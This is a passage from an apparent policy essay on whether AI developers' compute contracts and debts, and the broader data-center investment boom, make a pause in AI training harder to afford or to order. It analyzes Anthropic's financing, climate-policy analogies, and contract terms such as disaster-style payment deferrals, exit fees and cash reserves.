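Anthropic didn't mention its contracts or debts as a reason for changing the policy, and the timing doesn't show whether they mattered. The company was raising tens of billions of dollars that month, and its agreement with Broadcom for $42 billion of notes took effect on March 31, five weeks after the change. Anthropic may already have been negotiating the agreement when it changed the policy, and a promise to stop training would have worried anyone about to lend against five years of rent. But the competitive argument would apply even to a company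 with no debts, so it is enough to explain the decision.

In essays in September and November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress but rejected a pause, and said that Anthropic would stop if making AI safe proved impossible. That condition is harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which required Anthropic to pause if its safety measures weren't ready. Under Amodei's condition, it can continue while they aren't ready as long as they might be one day, and nobody is likely to prove that they never will be.

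His position fits a company that worries about competition, since Anthropic wouldn't fall behind in a slowdown that included its rivals. It also fits a company that worries about its bills, since a coordinated slowdown is the option Anthropic can most easily afford. Anthropic's support for one therefore doesn't show which worry matters more. Its response to an offer by rivals to pause completely would be more informative, because if it refused even though nobody would overtake it, competition couldn't be the reason.

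Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and read the whole offering document, criticizes how Anthropic presents itself there. In his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also concludes that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. On this account, competition also gives Anthropic a reason to speed up.

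Anthropic tells investors about the danger of moving too fast. On November 2 it warned that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its scaling policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and on November 10 it said it had met it. Crossing the threshold brings extra safety requirements, but not an automatic pause. A company that only wanted to reassure share buyers would have had good reason to delay this disclosure until after the sale.

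Anthropic has a response to the charge that its spending has left it unable to pause. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that developers have to arrange compute years before they know how much revenue it will bring in. They risk losing customers to competitors if they arrange too little and could be unable to pay for it if they arrange too much. He said that Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it has about a 90% chance of exceeding, so that it can meet its obligations if demand is lower than expected.

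That is a sensible precaution, and Anthropic's cash holdings suggest that the company took it seriously. But a forecast of weak demand for a company that keeps releasing better models doesn't cover a company that has stopped releasing them. Anthropic's commitments have also grown a great deal since he spoke. In its offering document, Anthropic told investors to expect investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). It also told them, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

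Anthropic seems to have signed these contracts because it expected to need the compute, and to have kept flexibility where suppliers allowed. There is little sign that it meant to bind itself. It kept the right to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which a company trying to bind itself would have given up. It also secures some data center space early but waits to order the chips until it is surer what it needs, so it can still avoid part of the spending.

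The contracts still constrain Anthropic, but less than one might expect from the $900.9 billion. In late 2026 it can afford to pause for a year or two, and its leaders have the votes to do so. If it spends the new money on more compute, or signs further contracts faster than its revenue grows, it will become unable to afford such a pause well before 2030.

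## Whether the investment makes governments less willing to order a pause

If a developer can afford to pause but chooses not to, only a government could make it pause. But a government that would have limited AI training before companies built their data centers may hesitate once jobs, pensions and lenders depend on them.

### Why a strict rule is hard to promise

A policy is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it but later has good reason to drop it. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) gives the example of a government that sets a high carbon tax so that companies will invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Companies that foresee this don't invest. With AI, the same problem would lead to too much investment, because companies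 that expect a government to back down from a pause have no reason to hold back.

Suppose a pause would prevent $100 billion of harm, and would cost the economy $30 billion plus half of whatever companies have invested. If they have invested $40 billion, the pause costs $50 billion and the government orders it. If they have invested $200 billion, it costs $130 billion and the government lets them continue. Investment is therefore safe from a pause only if the industry's total passes $140 billion, so each company should build if it expects the others to, and hold back otherwise.

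The investment could make governments less willing to order a pause even if no company intends that effect. One more data center barely changes the industry's total investment, so it would rarely be worth building just to protect the industry from a pause. Alphabet might be an exception, since it accounts for about a third of the five biggest spenders' commitments.

*All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) reached a similarly extreme result for climate policy. In its model, the government departs from the carbon tax it announced because companies lobby it or because it wants revenue. When investors foresee this, the only stable outcomes are no carbon tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. Neither outcome leaves stranded assets, because nobody builds a plant that the government will later make worthless.

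The outcome depends on the lobbying power of owners of land and fossil reserves, not that of energy companies. This is probably because competition leaves an energy company little profit to defend before it has built anything, while a coal deposit loses value as soon as people expect a tax. The closest equivalents in AI may be Nvidia's chip designs and sites with grid connections. Their owners would have reason to oppose a pause even before anyone built a data center.

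### A model with elections

Hagen and Kollenbach (2025), in *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections*, studied investors who don't know which party will set the tax. Their model has four steps:

1. The government decides how much to subsidize renewable energy.
2. Investors build fossil and renewable plants, which start up in the next period and last only for that period.
3. Voters elect a party, which sets the carbon tax.
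4. Owners run their fossil plants as long as the price of energy covers the fuel and the tax.

For example, suppose the price of energy is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold, and renewable plants supply 20 units. Each unit of fossil capacity costs $20 to build. Fuel costs $1 for the first unit of fossil energy, $2 for the second, and so on. One party would charge no carbon tax and the other would charge $40 a unit. (In the full model, each party's tax depends on what investors have built.) If investors were sure there would be no tax, they would build 30 units of fossil capacity.

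| Chance that the high-tax party wins | Fossil capacity built | Idle if that party wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 14 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

When the strict party has a 20% chance of winning, the last unit earns $25 if the low-tax party wins and nothing otherwise. Its expected earnings are $20, which just covers the cost of building it. Investors therefore hold back when they expect regulation, and plants stand idle only if the strict party wins when investors thought that unlikely.

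*The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019) describes the reverse case, in which a government abandons its climate plans and the market value of fossil fuel companies and their spending on exploration rise immediately. But the threat of regulation can also speed up the use of existing assets. Hagen and Kollenbach cite research in which the risk of a sudden change in climate policy may cause a "run on fossil fuels". A developer that expected a pause might similarly order fewer chips but hurry to finish its next training run.

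Several features of the election model fit AI well. Data centers take years to build, so companies have to invest before they know who will be in power. Chips last about as long as a presidential term. But the model assumes investors are too small to affect policy, whereas a few companies make most of the investment in AI. A pause would also strand less investment than a prohibitive carbon tax would, because a paused developer's chips can still serve customers, while a fossil plant has only one use.

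If these models are right, the heavy spending on AI suggests that investors think a long pause is unlikely, but it doesn't show why. They may expect governments to give way, or they may think that governments never wanted a pause.

### How much US growth depends on AI

By late 2025, investment in AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US economic growth, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. A government that believed this would be very reluctant to do anything that slowed construction.

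Other ways of counting give a much smaller figure. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a US company buys a $3 million rack of chips made abroad and puts it in a data center that cost $1.5 million to build, investment rises by $4.5 million but GDP rises by only $1.5 million.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. But in the revised figures, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). Analysts cited in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (Kommersant, 2026) estimated that AI equipment imports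 lowered growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, helped by consumer and government spending. Imports may have been unusually high because some companies had brought purchases forward to avoid a tariff due in December.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Growth wouldn't necessarily fall by that much if companies stopped buying the equipment, because imports would fall too. The Econbrowser calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centers and power stations, which uses far more American labor and would be a bigger loss.

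Other industries might also recover if AI used fewer resources. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in some areas can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since early 2025. But he attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. A crash in AI shares could therefore hurt the economy even if a drop in equipment purchases did little direct damage.

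### Who holds the debt

Stefan Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, counted about $520 billion of bonds issued by the largest cloud companies, mostly held by bond funds, insurers, pension funds and other institutions. He found another $250 billion of loans to data center projects, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured by chips and other assets. He also estimated that private-credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had provided about $200 billion. The total is a little over $1 trillion.

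Hepp then tested what would happen if AI-related shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders would lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, because a company can still pay its debts after its share price falls. Private-credit funds would take the first losses, which would pass to the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money. Banks would mostly be among the first to be repaid.

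These losses would probably emerge slowly. Many of the lenders don't depend on short-term funding, and private loans are rarely sold, so funds might mark the loans down over months or years. A government would then have less reason to fear a sudden banking crisis, but it would also find the total damage harder to estimate before deciding on a pause.

The European Central Bank is more worried about how the investments are connected. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that AI companies' share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, and that true demand for AI is hard to judge because companies finance one another. It found that banks had little direct exposure but could lose money through their links with other lenders. "A shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing," it added, as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming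 risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

The warning was about investors losing confidence. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions financing problems and competition from cheaper models as possible causes. A pause could also shake investors' confidence if they took it to mean that AI companies would never earn what they had forecast.

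In a letter to members of the European Parliament, ECB President Lagarde (2026) wrote that bond sales by large technology companies had so far had no significant effect on government bond yields. But she expected AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years and said the impact of that was uncertain.

### A pause compared with a collapse

Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that selling services from new data centers could soon contribute about as much to GDP as building them had. Most of that contribution would continue during a pause in training, but it would shrink in a collapse caused by weak demand.

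New construction is more vulnerable. Suppose a short pause cut a year's AI spending by $200 billion, and a collapse cut it by $600 billion. If two-thirds of that money would have gone to imported equipment, US production would fall directly by about $67 billion and $200 billion respectively, or roughly 0.2% and 0.6% of GDP.

Falling share prices could also reduce consumer spending. If AI-related shares lost $10 trillion in value, American households bore half the loss, and they cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, consumer spending would drop by $150 billion. A short pause would not necessarily cause such a large fall in share prices, since companies would keep their customers and save money on training.

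A long pause could come much closer to a collapse. If every developer canceled or renegotiated its orders for future computing power, builders and their lenders would suffer even if AI products were selling well. Schmedders points out that a large customer can hurt several investments at once by cutting its spending plans, without missing a payment. The bond manager Pimco, for instance, put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion into debt for one of Oracle's, but had sold about half of each by late October.

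### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors suffered very large losses in 2026 without any pause in AI scaling. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November, according to Schmedders, though AI shares rallied at the end of November.

President Trump blamed a crash in early November on the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days before. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI shares were already falling in October, when investors worried that revenue wouldn't justify the spending. The election is therefore unlikely to have been the only cause, but fear of regulation could still have contributed, because investors could have expected the result and sold early.

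The fall in share prices weakens one argument against a pause, since a government can't protect investors from large losses just by letting training continue. A pause after the fall would also destroy less market value. But lenders had already become reluctant to finance AI by the time prices fell, so a pause at that point could push weak borrowers into default.

### Protection or backlash

Local voters rejected data centers in November 2026, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy investment led governments to treat AI companies more gently as they built more. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that more than half of the 41 ballot measures were in Ohio, which already had over 200 data centers. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more.

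State politicians have taken up the issue too. New York has a freeze on permits, and in Texas, incoming governor Gina Hinojosa called during her campaign for a halt to new projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

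These voters mostly objected to the buildings. Trapnell lists their concerns as water, electricity, noise and land. Someone who dislikes a noisy data center may have no opinion about training more capable models. A construction ban also leaves existing chips running and helps the companies that own them by making the chips more valuable. The ban could still slow training indirectly, because scarce computing power would make new models more expensive to train, as MacCarthy and Klaus argue.

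National leaders have more reason to protect the industry, because they get credit for growth while the noise and higher electricity bills fall on particular towns. When the third-quarter growth figures came out, Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well." Yet the industry's spending didn't prevent July's proposal to let the government shut down the most powerful models.

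The buildout has clearly provoked limits on further building. No government has yet had to decide whether to order developers to stop training, so it is unknown whether the buildout would protect them from such an order.

### Making a pause cheaper to order

A government could reduce resistance by compensating companies for what they lose. But companies that expect compensation will build more. In the election example, investors facing a 50% chance of the carbon tax built 20 units. If the government promised to refund whatever they lost to the tax, they would build 30, and ten would stand idle if the strict party won. A government could limit this problem by paying only for equipment ordered before a cutoff date that has already passed.

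A government that orders a pause could also protect lenders and leave shareholders to bear their own losses. In Hepp's test, covering every loss on AI debt would cost at most $140 billion, a small fraction of what shareholders would lose. That might be enough to prevent a credit crisis, but lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful. Lenders could instead protect themselves in advance, for example by asking for change-in-law clauses in the contracts they lend against.

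Phasing in a limit would let companies use up much of the equipment's value first. At the 30% yearly decline assumed earlier, a rule announced two years ahead would apply to chips that had lost half their value. The government could also limit new training capacity immediately and leave existing chips alone, which would strand very little of the investment. Both approaches give developers time to rush out more capable models before the limit applies, so they suit a danger that is years away better than one that is close.

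Subsidies also affect how much investment a later pause would put at risk. In Hagen and Kollenbach's model, a government can subsidize renewable energy to change what investors build, and so influence the tax its successor will choose. A tax exemption for all data centers increases the investment at risk. A government that wanted to keep the option of a pause could instead limit the exemption to data centers designed to serve customers, which would still be used if training stopped.

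Hepburn and colleagues suggest handing the decision to someone with less reason to yield to pressure. They adapt this idea from monetary policy, where independent central banks set interest rates. For AI, a legislature could define in advance what evidence of danger requires a pause and give an independent agency the power to order it. Lawmakers could still overrule the agency, but they would have to do so openly, after it had found that the danger was real.

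## Financing terms that would leave room for a pause

Developers, suppliers and lenders could also make a pause cheaper by agreeing in advance how to handle payments during one. None of the contracts described earlier lets a developer delay or stop payment because it thinks its next model would be too dangerous to train, but several contain terms that lawyers could adapt for this purpose.

| Term | Nearest thing in AI contracts today | What would be new | Who would bear most of the cost |
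|---|---|---|---|
| Payment deferral | Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent | A safety trigger, and lenders who also agree to wait | Suppliers and lenders, in return for interest |
| Right to sublet or resell | CoreWeave must try to resell OpenAI's servers if OpenAI doesn't pay | A right to do this without defaulting first | The developer, or whoever guaranteed the chips' value |
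| Short lease or priced exit | SpaceX's 90-day notice and Meta's exit from Hyperion every four years | An exit fee for chips, with a formula set in advance | The developer |
| Cash reserve | An account that protects Broadcom | An account that opens during a pause | Shareholders |
| More share capital | Anthropic's public offering | Shares sold in place of borrowing or leasing | Shareholders |

The closest thing to a safety trigger is a right claimed by a supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though the press release about the deal didn't mention this. Such a right would let a competitor decide whether to take back the chips, since SpaceX trains its own models and could use the chips for that.

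### What Grenada's bondholders agreed to

Some governments can already postpone debt payments after a disaster. Hurricane Beryl struck Grenada in July 2024 and did damage worth about a third of the country's annual output, according to early government estimates in Climate Home's *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction*. The next month, Grenada became the first country to use a bond's disaster clause. It postponed two payments totaling just over $12.5 million on the $112 million bond and planned to defer about $5 million on a loan from Taiwan and two smaller loans, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

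Grenada's notice to bondholders, reprinted in The New Today's *Deferral of payment due to Beryl*, gives the main terms:

- CCRIF, a regional disaster insurance fund, must have paid Grenada for the storm and confirmed this in writing.
- The modeled loss must exceed $15 million. If it exceeds $30 million, Grenada can put off two half-yearly payments in a row.
- Deferred interest becomes part of the principal, on which the bond pays 7% a year.
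- Grenada must not have cut its own storm insurance since it issued the bond, unless CCRIF made the cut and refused to reverse it.

The last condition stops Grenada from saving money on insurance and relying on its lenders instead. Lenders could also trust CCRIF not to confirm a storm without good reason, because this one cost it $44 million. The two sides had negotiated the trigger at length, and Climate Home mentions wind speed and economic losses as possible measures.

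Barbados put a broader clause in the bonds it issued when it restructured its debt in 2018 and 2019, covering earthquakes and heavy rain as well as storms and allowing a deferral of up to two years. In 2022 it also issued debt with a pandemic clause. Lenders can add such terms to existing loans too. The World Bank (2024) said its staff worked around the clock after Hurricane Beryl to sign amendments that let governments suspend repayments.

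These clauses can miss a real disaster if their triggers are defined too narrowly. Jones reported that Beryl didn't trigger some other countries' clauses, including Jamaica's. Emily Wilkinson of the think tank ODI told Climate Home that creditors should forgive some payments, because delay "only kicks the can down the road."

We also can't infer from Grenada's bond what lenders would charge for such a clause in a new loan. Grenada's creditors accepted the clause while restructuring debt after a default, when their alternative might have been a worse deal.

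### Deferring an AI developer's payments

A similar clause for AI could let a developer postpone part of its payments for up to two years if an outside evaluator certified that a model had crossed a danger threshold named in the contract and that the developer had stopped training. This is an extrapolation from the hurricane clauses.

At the normal 9% rate on Broadcom's notes, deferring $10 billion of rent for two years would add about $1.9 billion to the bill. An ordinary lender might charge more, because Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic also had to put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes, so it might lose this financing when it most needed it.

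The supplier's lenders would have to agree as well. Suppose a customer's deferral cut the income of the CoreWeave subsidiary in the earlier example from $150 million to $100 million. The subsidiary could still pay its lenders, but its coverage ratio would fall below the required minimum. A pause clause in the customer's contract would therefore need a matching clause in the loan.

A developer could abuse such a clause because it chooses whether to pause, whereas Grenada can't cause a hurricane. A developer that had rented too much compute could claim to have found a danger and stop paying. Deferral makes this less attractive than cancellation would, because the developer still owes the money with interest, but it could still be a cheap loan. If a developer's bonds yielded 15%, as CoreWeave's did in October, deferring $1 billion for two years at 9% would save it about $130 million in interest.

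Lenders could reduce the temptation to fake a safety pause by charging more for each further deferral and by barring dividends and new chip orders until the developer has caught up on its payments. Having to stop training is also a deterrent, but a weak one for a developer that has concluded its next model won't be worth the money. That developer has the most reason to fake a pause, so it shouldn't be able to certify its own.

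Choosing the certifier is harder than it was for Grenada, because everyone can see a hurricane but experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A precise trigger, such as a score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, would be easy to check but could miss a danger nobody had thought to test for. With a vague trigger, the borrower and lender would end up in court over whether it had been met.

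An evaluator with staff inside the company could judge dangers that no formula covers, and Anthropic has said it will accept such an arrangement. The developer and its lenders could choose the evaluator jointly and pay it the same fee whatever it finds. An insurer with its own money at stake would be less likely to approve a false claim but more likely to reject a real one. CCRIF's clause limits this problem by using modeled losses, but AI has no equivalent yet.

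Checking that training has stopped is a separate task. A cloud company can measure power use and the traffic between racks, which would help distinguish a large training run from running models for customers. But a developer with several compute suppliers could continue training with another, so the evaluator would need access to all of them.

### Interest rates that depend on a target

Lenders could reward safety through the interest rate. In a sustainability-linked loan, the rate falls if the borrower meets a target, such as a cut in emissions, and usually rises if it doesn't. A similar loan to an AI developer could carry a lower rate while the developer keeps to its safety policy, including any promise to pause.

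Sustainability-linked loans have a discouraging record. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?* (Kai Du, Jarrad Harford and David Shin, 2023) found that borrowers tended to have good environmental and social records already and didn't improve them afterwards. The loans' initial interest rates weren't significantly lower than those on comparable loans. *ESG Lending* (Sehoon Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that borrowers' records got worse after they took out loans with little disclosure of the terms. Britain's financial regulator warned in 2023 of weak incentives and unambitious targets.

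The rate changes are also small, often a twentieth of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, that is $5 million a year, which wouldn't influence a decision about a training run costing billions. Some bonds have larger adjustments. When the Italian utility Enel missed an emissions target for 2023, the rate on several of its bonds rose by a quarter of a point. Even that would cost only $25 million a year on $10 billion.

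A large increase in the interest rate for a developer that broke its policy could have the wrong effect, because the developer would owe more just when it ought to stop and might need the money. Lowering the rate during a certified pause would be better, but lenders would then lose income when the borrower was weakest, so they would charge more at other times.

### Subletting and paying to leave

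A developer with a right to sublet could rent out its leased chips during a pause without asking the supplier's permission. This costs the supplier little as long as the original developer stays responsible for the rent. Suppliers may still object to a new user who competes with them. A contract could keep rivals from training on the chips by allowing subletting only for serving existing models, but someone would have to check how the chips were being used.

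Resale moves more of the risk to whoever guaranteed the chips' value. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the company is supporting the chips' residual value, up to the amount of the senior debt. That protects lenders if the chips lose value, but the announcement doesn't mention any right for Anthropic to return them early.

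Such a right would need a price. Suppose a supplier buys $100 million of chips with a five-year loan at 9%, repaid in equal yearly payments of $25.7 million, and the chips lose 30% of their value each year. The developer could leave at the end of any year by paying whatever the supplier would still owe its lender after selling the chips.

| Leaves after | Supplier still owes | Chips sell for | Exit fee | Exit fee if chips sell for half as much |
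|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $83 million | $70 million | $13 million | $48 million |
| 2 years | $65 million | $49 million | $16 million | $41 million |
| 3 years | $45 million | $34 million | $11 million | $28 million |
| 4 years | $24 million | $24 million | Nothing | $12 million |

After two years, leaving would cost $16 million, compared with $77 million for the three remaining loan payments. If several developers paused at once and this halved the price of used chips, leaving would cost $41 million. A fixed fee would protect the developer from a glut, but the supplier would then bear the risk, and its lenders would charge for it.

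A developer that uses this exit covers the debt whatever its reason for leaving. Unlike a deferral, the exit therefore doesn't need a safety trigger, and nobody has to judge whether the danger is real.

SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are examples of a much shorter commitment. Under the first, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion if the agreement lasts until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After the initial period, Anthropic could leave with 90 days' notice, during which it would pay about $3.75 billion in fees.

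SpaceX wanted the short lease because it might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, Musk explains in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A paused developer could avoid much of that cost because it wouldn't have to replace all the capacity. Short leases are therefore riskiest for a developer that plans to keep growing.

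Short-term compute contracts also cost more. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's compute expenses rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute accounted for the whole rise, Anthropic paid about 50% more for it than it would have under long contracts. The true premium could be higher or lower, because other spending changed too.

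Letting customers leave contracts cheaply could discourage suppliers from building at all. Kohli and colleagues note that contracts now have to satisfy lenders, so customers have had to give up some of their more aggressive termination rights. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reports that lenders were nervous about an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, whose debt came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision.

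An exit fee that covers the supplier's debt answers most of this objection for chips, but it works less well for power plants. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements last 20 years, with minimum payments and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. Nobody would finance a gas plant for one customer that could leave cheaply after two years. If exit rights do lead suppliers to build somewhat less, a later pause would leave less equipment idle.

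### How large a reserve would have to be

A developer could also save for a pause. Suppose it owes $40 billion a year and would still earn $25 billion a year while paused. Covering the $15 billion annual shortfall for two years would take a reserve of $30 billion, or $40 billion if salaries and other costs added $5 billion a year.

If the developer could relet half its capacity, which costs it $20 billion a year, the answer would depend on the rent:

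| Rent, as a share of what the capacity costs | Income from reletting | Yearly gap | Reserve for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| A quarter | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Half | $10 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Three-quarters | $15 billion | None | None |

If new tenants paid half price, taking six months to find them would raise the reserve from $10 billion to $15 billion. A careful developer would assume it would find no tenants at all, because its rivals might pause too and flood the market with spare chips.

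Shareholders bear the cost of a reserve. If the developer borrowed the $30 billion at 9% and earned 4% on it in safe bonds, it would lose $1.5 billion a year. Existing lenders should welcome the reserve and might charge less for other loans. Lenders to large projects often require borrowers to hold about six months of debt payments in reserve. A reserve equal to six months of this developer's bills would be $20 billion, enough for a 16-month pause.

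A credit line arranged in advance would be cheaper to keep. Grenada drew $20 million from one that the World Bank had set up for disasters. But a bank would have to promise to lend to an AI developer that had just stopped training, and few banks would do that for an ordinary fee.

Managers can spend cash in an ordinary account on more chips, so it isn't a reliable reserve. The developer could put the money in a restricted account and allow withdrawals only to pay bills during a certified pause. It could also make its income during a pause more dependable by signing customers to long contracts. Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum spending they can't cancel, Kahn reports. Those customers would keep paying for a while even if a rival released a better model.

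### Shares in place of debt

Suppose $15 billion of the developer's $40 billion in yearly bills were payments on a five-year loan of about $58 billion at 9%. If the developer had sold $58 billion of shares instead, it would owe only $25 billion a year, which it could pay out of its income during a pause. Selling $30 billion of shares to fund a reserve would be cheaper, but the reserve would cover only two years of a pause.

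Issuing new shares would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. At Anthropic's offering price, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, $58 billion of new shares would be about 5% of the company. New shareholders would also want a higher expected return than lenders do, because they would bear the first losses.

Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and not yet spent most of it, Mowshowitz wrote in October. But most of its obligations are leases and service contracts, not loans. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, Global Data Center Hub reports. Share capital would reduce those obligations only if Anthropic used it to buy chips instead of leasing them. Its shareholders would then bear the loss if the chips sat idle, but Anthropic would owe no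 rent on them.

Money from shareholders makes a pause affordable but gives managers no reason to choose one. Jensen warned that managers with plenty of cash and little debt may build more.

If only one developer insisted on any of these terms, it would probably pay more for compute than its rivals, or get less of it. Disaster clauses faced a similar problem, and in 2022 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published standard wording that any government could use. Large lenders could publish standard wording for AI contracts, or a regulator could require pause terms in every new contract above a certain size, so that no developer would be at a disadvantage for having them.
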